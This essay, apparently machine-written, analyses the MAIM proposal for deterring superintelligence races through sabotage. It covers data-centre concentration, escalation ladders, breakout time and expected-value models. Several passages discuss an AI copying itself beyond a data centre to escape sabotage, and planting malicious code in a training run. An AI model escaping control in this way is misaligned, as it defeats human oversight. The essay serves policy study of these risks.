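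Hendrycks and Khoja next argue that large AI projects are easy to sabotage. They point to data centres that are too big and too hot to put underground easily, lax security at most AI companies, and supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs to stay ahead. Intelligence services and military cyber units would also need little persuading to prepare attacks, because it is already their job to spy on rivals and plan how to disrupt their technology.

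A state that wants an AI monopoly has to expect sabotage if its rivals are capable of it and have good reason to do it. Suppose a project costs 100, would be worth 1,000 if it succeeded, and has a 50% chance of success if left alone. Its expected value is 500, so the state goes ahead. If rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it, the chance of success drops to 5% and the expected value to 50, which is less than the cost, so the state is deterred by denial. But if the state values dominance at 10,000, the expected value is still 500 even with the risk of sabotage, and the state goes ahead.

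### How concentrated computing is

Sabotage is easiest when a project's computing is in a few places. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the AI data centre with the most power in November 2026 was the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI works partly from satellite images and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking of the top sites could be wrong. But a foreign government can find these buildings, since a research group can do so from public evidence.

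Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25% and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from such companies.

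A saboteur has to attack individual data centers, though, and five companies can own many of them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, an average of about half a percent each. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world total. If a saboteur wrecked a developer's largest site, the developer might be able to rent capacity elsewhere, though perhaps not enough in one place for its biggest training runs. The figures therefore support the claim that a rival could disrupt a particular project much more than the claim that it could halt a country's AI research, which might require attacks on dozens of sites.

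The United States and China are also unequally exposed to attacks on data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, although Horinger has about 18% of its electrical capacity. In an exchange of attacks, the United States would have more computing power to lose, and China would have less to fall back on.

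The record for computing power at one of these sites has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin would reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Larger sites make better targets, but the largest now go from empty land to operation in less than two years. A country that could still get chips might replace a destroyed site in about that time, so sabotage would probably delay a determined government rather than stop it, as Stuxnet delayed Iran.

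### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a rival's possible responses in order of severity:

- espionage, to find out what the other state is building
- covert sabotage, which the victim may mistake for an accident
- overt cyberattack
- physical attack on data centres
- wider hostilities, which may include threats to things unrelated to AI

Governments can use espionage to learn whether there is a project to stop, but espionage alone doesn't stop one. Sabotage, cyberattack and physical attack deter by denial, meaning they make the project less likely to succeed. Wider hostilities add punishment, which matters if the state running the project values dominance so highly that denial cannot deter it. Delaney's list of possible actions extends to using nuclear weapons, though he thinks each step is much less likely than the milder ones before it.

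Starting low gives both sides time to negotiate and lets a government show how seriously it takes a project before it does anything that might start a war. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that a good escalation ladder should have no large jumps in severity and should offer clear ways to climb down. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

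The milder steps have precedents. Besides Stuxnet, Barnett and Scher cite Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme. They also note that most past sabotage took place in wartime, and that destroying data centres would dramatically change relations between the United States and China. AI data centres are closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so the victim could mistake an attack meant as a limited warning for the beginning of something bigger.

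### Is MAIM already the default?

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will respond to a bid for superintelligence with sabotage or threats of it, so no state will build it alone. They also recommend that governments make this situation more stable, because they consider it the safest realistic path. Delaney calls the prediction "descriptive MAIM" and the recommendation "normative MAIM." Someone could accept the prediction and still want to escape the situation, or doubt the prediction and wish it were true.

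The original paper is inconsistent about how far its prediction has already come true. Hendrycks and colleagues variously write that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, that the world is "already approaching" it, and that it "may soon exist". Hendrycks and Khoja later called the default "unstructured preemption", which their proposals would turn into something more stable. On that account, only the motive and means for sabotage arise by default, and stable deterrence would have to be built.

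Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as the possible saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be disempowered, a 60% chance that it would then act against American projects, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. Putting each step at 80% would still give only 51%.

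Delaney's 25% estimate may leave out the cases in which deterrence works best, because he counts the second step as true only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If the United States held back for fear of sabotage and China never attacked, MAIM would have succeeded but the second step would be false. The estimate is therefore closer to the chance that sabotage happens and works than to the chance that the threat of sabotage restrains anyone.

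The recommendation depends on the alternative. Suppose an unrestrained race has a 50% chance of ending in an AI catastrophe, and that MAIM would cut this to 20% by slowing development but add a 10% chance of nuclear war. The chance of avoiding both disasters would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, compared with 50% in the race. If the race carried only a 15% risk and MAIM cut it to 5%, the chances would be nearly equal, at about 86% with MAIM and 85% in the race. Delaney also asks how someone values a future shared with China against one that the United States dominates, which no such calculation can settle.

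Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even if it did not stop a state from seeking superintelligence. Rivals could push the state towards safer methods by tying their harshest threats to the riskiest ones, especially intelligence recursion. If the state refused both inspection and negotiation, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only some years, until governments can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

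Barnett and Scher are less hopeful. They agree that such a regime may be a default and that it could slow AI development without much cooperation, but they think it carries a high risk of war. It would also not prevent all accidents. Even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither was seeking dominance, both might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

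### Making the standoff more stable

The measures that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend each have a model in nuclear strategy:

| Measure | Purpose | Nuclear model |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the escalation ladder | Keep a limited act of sabotage from looking like the start of a war | Mapping the steps that lead to a nuclear launch |
| Put large data centres in remote places | Reduce deaths if someone attacks them | Putting missile silos far from cities |
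| Do not harden AI projects | Keep every project open to sabotage | The 1972 ABM Treaty |
| Allow inspection and verification | Let rivals tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services | The Open Skies Treaty |

Some of these models are weaker than they look. The Soviet Union never agreed to the best-known escalation ladder, the 44 rungs that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The United States did not always place missile silos away from cities; the Air Force surrounded Tucson, Arizona, with eighteen of them, for example. Open Skies, which allows unarmed flights over other members' territory, was hardly a Cold War practice. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused, and governments signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Both the United States and Russia have since left it.

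The ABM Treaty is the closest parallel, because it also kept the peace by limiting protection. But it left each country free to harden its silos and hide its submarines, whereas under MAIM the AI project has to stay vulnerable. A state that hardens its project might only want to keep out thieves, but its rivals may conclude that it is preparing a bid for dominance.

The ban on hardening also conflicts with another part of the strategy. The Center for AI Safety summary calls for governments to guard the weights of AI models, the numbers that store what a model has learned, as closely as classified intelligence so that terrorists cannot steal them. According to Barnett and Scher, security therefore has to be strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough to let rival states spy on a project and sabotage it. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the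 highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies, while anyone who prefers the race should want hardened data centres and a firm American promise to retaliate against sabotage. He expects research on verification to be useful either way.

Inspection would give governments more time to respond. Barnett and Scher define breakout time as the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. The regime can work only if

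*time to detect a violation + time to decide and respond < breakout time*

If a rival needs four months to detect a secret project and three to respond, it will be too late to stop one that takes six months. Inspections that reduced detection to one month would leave two months to spare. Governments could also make a secret project take longer by dismantling some data centres or chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher suggest a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines, so that governments don't have to guess what those sites contain.

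The inspections might include checks on where AI chips are and the use of AI systems to examine a data centre without revealing its secrets to human visitors. Hendrycks and colleagues also raise the possibility of joint off-switches, which could let a rival stop a dangerous project without attacking it. Governments have little reason to accept any of this while they expect to win the race. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage would give them a reason, since a state that opened its data centres could show rivals that there was nothing to attack.

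### Acting before an attack

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja granted that MAIM and MAD have different structures. They wrote that MAD is built on retaliation, while MAIM is a form of "AI preemption". Hendrycks and colleagues had been less clear in the original paper, where they used the phrase "preventive sabotage" in the abstract but "retaliatory response" in the conclusion.

A state with secure retaliatory forces can wait until it is attacked before it responds, but a saboteur has to act before the harm occurs. It therefore has to estimate whether the project would produce superintelligence, when that would happen, and what the owner would do with it. All three estimates could be wrong even if its spies report everything accurately.

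Waiting would improve the estimates, but it might make sabotage less effective. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's project is dangerous. The government would lose 100 if a dangerous project went ahead, and it loses 20 by attempting sabotage, whether or not the attempt works. If it acts now, it has a 90% chance of stopping the project. Its expected loss is 20 for the sabotage plus 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 for a dangerous project that survives, or 23. There is also a 70% chance that the project it attacked was harmless.

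Now suppose that it would know for certain in six months and could limit itself to sabotaging a dangerous project. The expected loss from waiting depends on how well sabotage would still work by then:

| Chance that sabotage works in six months | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | Wait |
| 50% | 21 | Wait |
| 40% | 24 | Act now |

If sabotage will work as well later as it does now, waiting is clearly best. A country with secure submarines is in roughly that position, because waiting for better information does not weaken its ability to retaliate. But when the chance of successful sabotage falls quickly, a government does better on average by attacking than by waiting, even when a project is probably harmless. The measures against hardening and secrecy are meant to slow that fall.

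Most of what Hendrycks and Khoja call preemption is therefore prevention. They call a threat "imminent" when a project may soon produce a dangerous capability, even if nobody has decided to attack. Sabotage would be preemption only if a state already had superintelligence and seemed about to use it, and by then sabotage might no longer be possible.

Researchers at RAND called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that those words better describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage could be a proportionate form of self-defence. On this view, the bid for dominance is the aggressive act, and the saboteur is responding to it. That may help to justify the sabotage, but the saboteur still has to judge whether a particular project is a bid for dominance or a commercial product.

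### Why MAIM might not need retaliation or attribution

Some critics objected that sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation and that the victim may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are the wrong standards. A rival would disrupt a project because it looked dangerous, not in response to an attack, so MAIM does not need a secure force held back for retaliation. They add that MAD has lasted even though its own assumptions have been under strain.

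A threat of sabotage is in one respect easier to believe than a threat of nuclear revenge. Retaliating after a nuclear attack cannot bring back the cities, which is why Schelling had to ask why anyone would do it. A state that sabotages a dangerous project in time gets what it wanted. But fear of what the victim might do in return may still deter that state, particularly if the victim has nuclear weapons, even though MAIM does not use retaliation to deter the builder.

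Hendrycks and Khoja's point about attribution follows from deterrence by denial. A government deciding whether to spend $50 billion on a project cares about the chance that the project will fail. If it expects sabotage, it has a reason not to start, whether the saboteur would be China, Russia or an unknown group. Anonymity might even prevent a war, since a victim that cannot identify the saboteur will have more trouble retaliating.

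But the more carefully a saboteur hides its work, the less well that work can warn the other government to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, if other communication fails, early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. For that to work, the rival has to know that somebody attacked it and roughly why. Training runs can fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a company that blames a software fault will fix the fault and try again.

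## 2025: which conditions of nuclear deterrence the proposal lacks

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that they think made MAD work. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Their objection has some merit, but a threat to strike first also has requirements, and most of the seven conditions correspond to one of them.

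| Condition that MAD met | Wildeford and Delaney's view of MAIM | What a threat to strike first needs |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing | A line that the builder can recognise before crossing it |
| Attacks that the victim can see coming | Missing | Evidence of what an unfinished project could do |
| Certainty about who attacked | Missing | Nothing, unless the victim retaliates |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Doubtful | Access to the target until the moment of sabotage |
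| Retaliation that almost certainly succeeds | Doubtful | Sabotage that stops the project or delays it long enough |
| Weapons that stay under their owner's control | Doubtful | Time to act before an AI escapes |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing | The same |

Attribution matters less under the proposal than in MAD, because a builder can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, but it matters again if the builder wants to retaliate. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it cannot otherwise compete. If Russian hackers wrecked an American training run and Washington blamed Beijing, the United States and China could end up in conflict even though neither had attacked the other.

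Nuclear weapons do nothing until someone launches them, so a country can keep them for decades without using them, but an advanced AI might act on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja treat this risk of losing control as another reason for rivals to sabotage a project. Humans would supervise very little during an intelligence recursion, so even the builder's allies would have grounds for alarm. The same risk also shortens the time available for sabotage, because bombing a data centre may achieve little once an AI has copied itself elsewhere.

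### Where to draw the line

A nuclear attack is a single event, while AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney use the term "salami slicing problem" for the possibility that a builder keeps advancing through steps that are each too small to justify a war.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival achieved dominance, and 30 in the conflict that sabotage would set off. It should sabotage the rival once it thinks dominance is more than 30% likely. The rival advances in steps that each raise the probability by 3 points, so each step adds an expected loss of only 3, which is too little to justify a conflict. After the eleventh step the expected loss is 33, and a government that kept track of the total would know it was time to act. But because that step looks no worse than the ten before it, the government would find it hard to explain to its allies why it acted then, and the rival,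 having taken ten steps safely, would have little reason to expect sabotage after the next one.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at recursion, when a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They agree that a threat triggered by "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human abilities) would be too vague to work, but recursion is a more specific activity. Even so, a project would approach that point gradually. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of research its models "lead" had risen, and a line at full autonomy would have allowed that whole rise. A line at 50% of research would look arbitrary, and a foreign government would have to rely on the company's own measurements to enforce it.

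The builder might not know how close it is to the line either. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis points out that AI tends to improve at many things together, so a company that trains a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict how good a new model will be even in one field, and they often find ways to make it much more capable after training. A company could therefore cross the line without expecting to, and threats cannot deter it from doing something it does not foresee.

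Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that red lines do not need to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Delaney adds that NATO has never specified what a Russian aircraft or drone would have to do before a member shot it down, but the uncertainty probably still restrains Russia.

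In these examples, the act is easy to recognize even though the threshold is vague. Everyone would notice if the power went out, and an air force knows when it has sent a jet across a border. With AI, both the threshold and the rival's distance from it are uncertain. A vague threshold can make a builder cautious, but it doesn't help a saboteur decide when to act.

### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments would struggle to monitor their rivals' progress in AI. They can count chips and data centres, but satellite images don't show better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data, which also drive progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models. Senior officials from both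 the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts and to be spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Chinese spies probably have the easier job because security at American companies is lax, although many Chinese companies publish their models. Spying can itself raise tensions, because a spy with enough access to measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its methods. A government that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its AI look less capable than it is.

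Arnold worries about two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was seeking superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. The first mistake would be common if real recursions were rare.

Suppose intelligence services suspect 1,000 projects, of which 5%, or 50, are in a recursion. They raise an alarm about 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others. That gives 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 32% of the 140 alarms are correct. With the figures in the salami example, a government should act once the probability passes 30%, so it would sabotage all 140 projects, 95 of them harmless. No country has 1,000 such rivals, but by the same reasoning a single alarm has about a 32% chance of being correct.

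Better intelligence helps a great deal:

| Evidence required before raising an alarm | Share of alarms that are right | Real recursions missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One source, 10% false-alarm rate | 32% | 5 |
| One source, 2% false-alarm rate | 70% | 5 |
| Two independent sources, each with a 10% false-alarm rate | 81% | about 10 |

The third row assumes the two sources make their mistakes independently. If both rely on a site's electricity use, the second adds little. The results also depend on the 5% figure, which is invented. If 30% of suspected projects were in a recursion, the first row's share would rise from 32% to 79%, so the same evidence would become more convincing as automated research spread.

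Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but say this is a danger of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections. Inspections could cut the rate of false alarms. Abecassis finds the argument circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to force rivals to accept inspections, but the threat is hard to make without the knowledge that inspections would provide. The only solution he sees is for a government to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival allows inspections, and states have reason to resist such blackmail.

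The circularity may not be complete. Governments already know roughly where the big data centres are and can learn more by spying, which may be enough for a crude initial threat. Barnett and Scher note that states can improve their ability to monitor rival projects and to sabotage them. But a threat based on crude information will have a high rate of false alarms at first, and the inspections that would lower it will come later, if at all.

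Arnold also fears a spiral like the one Schelling studied, in which each side decides to strike first because it expects sabotage. This part of his case looks weaker. A nuclear first strike can benefit the attacker by destroying weapons that would otherwise hit it. But wrecking a data centre leaves a rival's hackers, agents and missiles in place, so the rival can still sabotage the attacker's projects. A defender of MAIM made much the same point in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article. The spiral would become more likely if states came to depend on AI to carry out their cyberattacks, because destroying a rival's data centre would then also reduce its capacity for sabotage.

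### How long a recursion would take

Abecassis suggests that a recursion might finish before anyone identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja, who take him to mean days or weeks, answer that most projections allow months or years. Estimates by Chan and colleagues support this answer, since they expected a tenfold speed-up to take about a year and a half. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff within "minutes, hours, or days", which would defeat any plan for sabotage. To move that fast, an AI would have to improve itself without the long training runs that developers now rely on.

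But a saboteur cannot use all of those months. Suppose a recursion takes twelve months to produce a decisive lead, and a rival needs three months to confirm its suspicions and agree on a response. The rival has one month to spare if the first eight months look like ordinary automated programming, but too little time to respond if the first ten do. Abecassis thinks the step from acceptable automation to a dangerous lead could be very short, so a line drawn at the recursion leaves almost no margin for error.

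Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments could then draw their lines earlier. Abecassis also wants this, and suggests limiting the manufacture of advanced chips or the amount of computing power anyone can concentrate in one place, both of which are far easier to monitor than an algorithm. These limits would also restrict a great many harmless projects, and he accepts that they would delay some of the benefits of AI. A government may also find it harder to convince anyone that it would start a conflict over a chip factory than over a machine that was about to make its owner dominant.

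### How large a lead anyone has

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". So far, China has accepted a moderate one. Wildeford and Delaney put the gap at about six months in 2025. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Abecassis asked why governments showed no sign of already sabotaging each other's AI, beyond export controls on chips. One answer is that a lead of this size does not frighten governments enough for them to resort to sabotage.

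Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could change that quickly. Suppose the leader starts one and moves at ten times the usual pace, while a rival seven months behind continues at the usual pace. When the rival reaches the leader's starting point seven months later, the leader has made 70 months of progress, so its lead has grown from seven months to almost six years. If the recursion only tripled the leader's pace, the lead would grow to 21 months.

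The tenfold case assumes that the leader speeds up overnight rather than over a year or more. The rival would probably also be using AI to speed up its own research, and it might steal the leader's model. But a stolen model is less useful to a country without enough chips to run it, and China has far fewer chips than the United States.

Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that any such leap will happen. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, sooner in some fields than others. Scientists would still have to test discoveries and factories would still have to make things, so an advantage in software would take years to become an advantage in weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites another analyst, Coates, who concluded that a single country with powerful AI would be unlikely to gain a decisive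 strategic advantage from it. We cannot tell from the 2026 gap who is right. But the present lead has not provoked the reaction that Hendrycks and his co-authors predict for a large one, so MAIM depends on a forecast of what a recursion would do.

### Sabotage that only delays

The effect of sabotage is much less predictable than that of a retaliatory strike in MAD, which is almost certain to cause terrible damage. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might soon notice interference, and they can then restore the last good copy. Even Stuxnet damaged only a small share of Iran's centrifuges, as Abecassis notes, and AI hardware is more varied and has many owners. In war games that he took part in or knew of, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress at a slower pace. He had not seen sabotage or even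 missile strikes halt development in any game, though he admits that the sample is small.

Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Stopping a single project would take far fewer hits if the developer could not move the work elsewhere.

Delaney describes two ways a saboteur might do more lasting harm. The first is to hide malicious code in a training run, or merely claim to have done so. The builder might then hesitate to trust the finished model with the military tasks that would give it dominance. The second is to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the United States. This could wreck electronics across the continent and set AI back by years, but it would also damage hospitals, water supplies and much else, and would very likely start a nuclear war.

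Delay might be enough if a saboteur's aim is to keep up. Suppose China is seven months behind, and sabotage delays American developers by six months while Chinese work continues. China would then be only one month behind, even though the United States could rebuild everything it had lost. But the United States could do the same to China. Abecassis's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that MAIM would prevent superintelligence than against the claim that it would stop one country from getting far ahead.

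### What a state gains by stopping

A threat works only if obeying it is better than defying it. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller objected that MAIM fails this test because a state loses its programme whether it halts or is sabotaged. They wrote that halting has "essentially the same costs" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja), so a state might as well race and hope to avoid sabotage.

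The value of racing, compared with never starting, is

*(1 − q) × V − q × S − C*

Here *q* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, *V* is the value of the prize, *S* is any harm the state suffers from sabotage beyond losing the project, and *C* is the cost of racing. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the cost is 10, and rivals have an 80% chance of stopping the project:

| Harm beyond losing the project (*S*) | Value of racing |
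|---|---|
| 0 | +10 |
| 5 | +6 |
| 12.5 | 0 |
| 20 | −6 |

An 80% chance of failure is not enough to deter this state if the project is all it can lose. Rivals would have to raise the chance above 90%, or threaten additional harm of more than 12.5, such as attacks on other industries or the armed forces. If the prize were worth 1,000, they would have to raise the chance of failure above 99% or threaten additional harm of more than 237. Abecassis also concludes, without using numbers, that sabotage that merely delays a project cannot outweigh the prospect of world dominance, so MAIM would have to rely on wider punishment, which is more likely to escalate out of control.

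Deterrence is harder still once a state has begun, because stopping will not recover the money already spent. If the state has spent the whole 10, carrying on is worth 20 − 0.8 × *S*, so rivals must threaten harm of more than 25. A threat of 20 would have kept it from starting but will not make it stop. Threats of sabotage should therefore work best early, which is also when a project looks least dangerous.

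The calculations so far give stopping a value of zero, but its value could be negative. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race despite a high risk of catastrophe because they see defeat and loss of sovereignty as worse. If a government expects to lose 15 by stopping, because its rival may carry on in secret, it will race even with *S* at 20, since the payoff of −6 from racing is better than −15.

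But stopping could also be worth something. Hendrycks and Khoja want to reserve the harshest threats for especially risky methods such as a recursion, which would leave a country free to sell and use ordinary AI. If that freedom and the confidence that its rival had also stopped were worth 15 to the government, it would stop without any threat of extra harm, because racing would be worth only 10. So the RAND objection is strongest if stopping means giving up the whole AI programme, and much weaker if a government can give up only the dangerous part, though Abecassis doubts that anyone could separate that part so neatly from the rest.

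Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection. If that raised *C* from 10 to 17, racing would be worth −1 instead of +6 when *S* is 5, provided the protection did not lower *q*. The formula also calculates an average return, but leaders may not base their decisions on it. Abecassis thinks a cautious government might refuse to gamble a huge investment on a one-in-five chance even if the average return was positive. He also thinks fear of a rival could push it to take risks it would normally avoid.

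### Deterring the saboteur

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project also risks retaliation. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite very similar American threats as evidence that vague red lines deter. If they are right, the threats might also deter China from attacking American data centres, though it is not clear that they would cover data centres. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described the lack of a clear American deterrence strategy for AI as a significant gap. It recommended that the government commit to specific responses to the theft of models or attacks on AI infrastructure, and gave sanctions and diplomatic consequences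 as examples rather than military action.

A nuclear threat in defence of a data centre is hard to believe, because carrying it out could bring nuclear retaliation on the United States. Small acts of sabotage are therefore probably difficult to deter, but large ones may be easier. Delaney notes that American officials do not seem able to tell whether Chinese long-range missiles headed for the United States are nuclear. They would have to decide how to respond before the missiles landed.

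Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that the United States will achieve dominance, and would count either dominance or war as a loss of 100:

| Method | Fall in the chance of American dominance | Added chance of war | Net gain to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 5 points | 1 point | +4 |
| Missile strikes | 30 points | 40 points | −10 |

China would use the cyberattack but not the missiles. If it thought American dominance was certain, and that missile strikes would reduce the chance by 50 percentage points, the strikes would be worth +10 and the threat of them would be credible. So the sabotage that states are most willing to carry out is too weak to stop a determined builder, and they would use the stronger kind only if they thought a rival's dominance was almost certain.

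*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race but warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Mazarr adds that a state could defeat the whole strategy by reaching superintelligence before anyone attacked and using it to block the attack. A rival that expected this would feel pressure to act while it still could, on whatever evidence it had. In their earlier essay, Mazarr and his colleagues foresaw "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

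Hendrycks and Khoja regard most of these dangers as consequences of the race itself, because states would be tempted to attack a project that threatened them whether or not anyone had written a theory about it. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM against the charge that it created the danger, but it does not answer the doubt about credibility. A state too frightened of nuclear war to carry out a serious attack will not deter anyone by drawing up an escalation ladder.

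### Whether the two governments believe it

Wildeford and Delaney's last condition, shared understanding, matters as much for sabotage as for retaliation. A threat cannot deter a government that has not noticed it. MAIM works only if both governments see the most advanced training runs as close to an act of war, but companies train AI models every day without anyone objecting, while a missile attack on a data centre would be an outrage.

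Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attitudes follow strategic reality, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are right about 1930, but the superpowers accepted MAD, to the extent that they ever did, after everybody had seen what a nuclear weapon could do. A government considering sabotage would have to act before anyone had seen a superintelligence.

As of early 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to share the fear that MAIM requires. Mazarr reported that American officials assumed their country was ahead and could stay ahead. Most accounts of Chinese thinking described a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's type of AI can lead to superintelligence, so a breakthrough could catch Beijing by surprise. Some Western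 scholars are sceptical too. In an article for Perry World House, Erica Lonergan used the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors as an example of the "hype" about what military AI will do to deterrence.

Delaney's 25% estimate for MAIM depends heavily on these beliefs. He multiplies his probabilities that China is afraid (70%), that China acts (60%) and that the United States retreats (60%). All three figures are his own judgement, and no dataset exists that could test them. *Demonstrating Restraint* says that writers on the subject disagree sharply about how likely preventive conflict is.

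Delaney describes the three steps as "largely independent". He does not need that assumption if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But it is hard to think that way consistently, and the answer can change a lot if the figures are really separate estimates. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, both governments take superintelligence very seriously, and each step has a 90% chance. In the other, they do not, and the chances are 50%, 30% and 30%. The averages are 70%, 60% and 60%, but the chance that all three steps happen is about 39%, compared with the 25% given by multiplying the averages.

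Other links between the steps could lower the estimate. Delaney points out that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back hard. China may also expect to catch up by stealing American models, in which case it would not need to attack.

Two readers who commented on Delaney's article disagreed with him in opposite directions. One thought the 70% was far too high, because Chinese technology executives could always assure the country's leaders that they were only slightly behind. The other gave 90%, 95% and 70% for mild sabotage such as cyberattacks, which multiply to about 60%. For extreme measures, this reader replaced the 95% with 20%, which lowers the product to about 13%. On that view, the most likely outcome is a long campaign of low-level sabotage that delays superintelligence by a few years at most, without either country ever agreeing to slow down.

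## 2025 and 2026: whether threats of sabotage speed up the race

A government that expects sabotage might slow its AI project to avoid provoking an attack. It might instead hurry, hide its computers and put its armed forces in charge, in which case MAIM would have made the race more dangerous. The argument that threats of sabotage speed up the race combines four mechanisms. Only one appears in the literature in roughly this form, and the other three are inferences from points that writers have made for other purposes.

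| How a threat could speed up the race | Where the argument comes from |
|---|---|
| Builders rush to finish before an attack | An inference from Mazarr's warning that a state could reach superintelligence first and use it to block the attack |
| Builders move to hidden, dispersed or hardened sites | Delaney, who describes this as a way to keep racing under attack |
| States compete for AI that can carry out or stop cyberattacks | An inference from the discussion of cyber defence in *Against racing to AGI* |
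| Governments treat AI as a security emergency | An inference from Hendrycks and Khoja's picture of an all-out race |

### Finishing before the attack

Suppose that sabotage stops AI projects at a constant rate of 10% a month. The chance that a project survives to completion is

*e^(−monthly rate × months)*

where *e* is about 2.718. A project that takes 24 months survives with a probability of about 9%, and one that takes 12 months with a probability of about 30%, so haste pays. But if haste also doubles the rate of sabotage, the 12-month project is back at 9%.

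| Length of project | Monthly rate of sabotage | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 10% | 9% |
| 12 months | 10% | 30% |
| 12 months | 15% | 17% |
| 12 months | 20% | 9% |
| 12 months | 30% | 3% |

A faster schedule leaves rivals less time for sabotage but may provoke them to attempt it more often. Halving the schedule therefore helps a builder only if the rate of sabotage less than doubles.

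Rushed work is also more likely to end in an accident. Suppose that a finished system is worth 100, the project costs 10, and halving the schedule adds a 40% chance of an accident that wipes out the system's value. Without a threat of sabotage, the slow project is worth 90 and the fast one 50, so the government chooses the slow one. Under a 10% monthly rate of sabotage, the slow project is worth about −1 and the fast one about 8, so the government chooses the fast one despite the added risk of an accident. But if haste doubles the rate of sabotage, the fast project is worth about −5, and the government starts neither.

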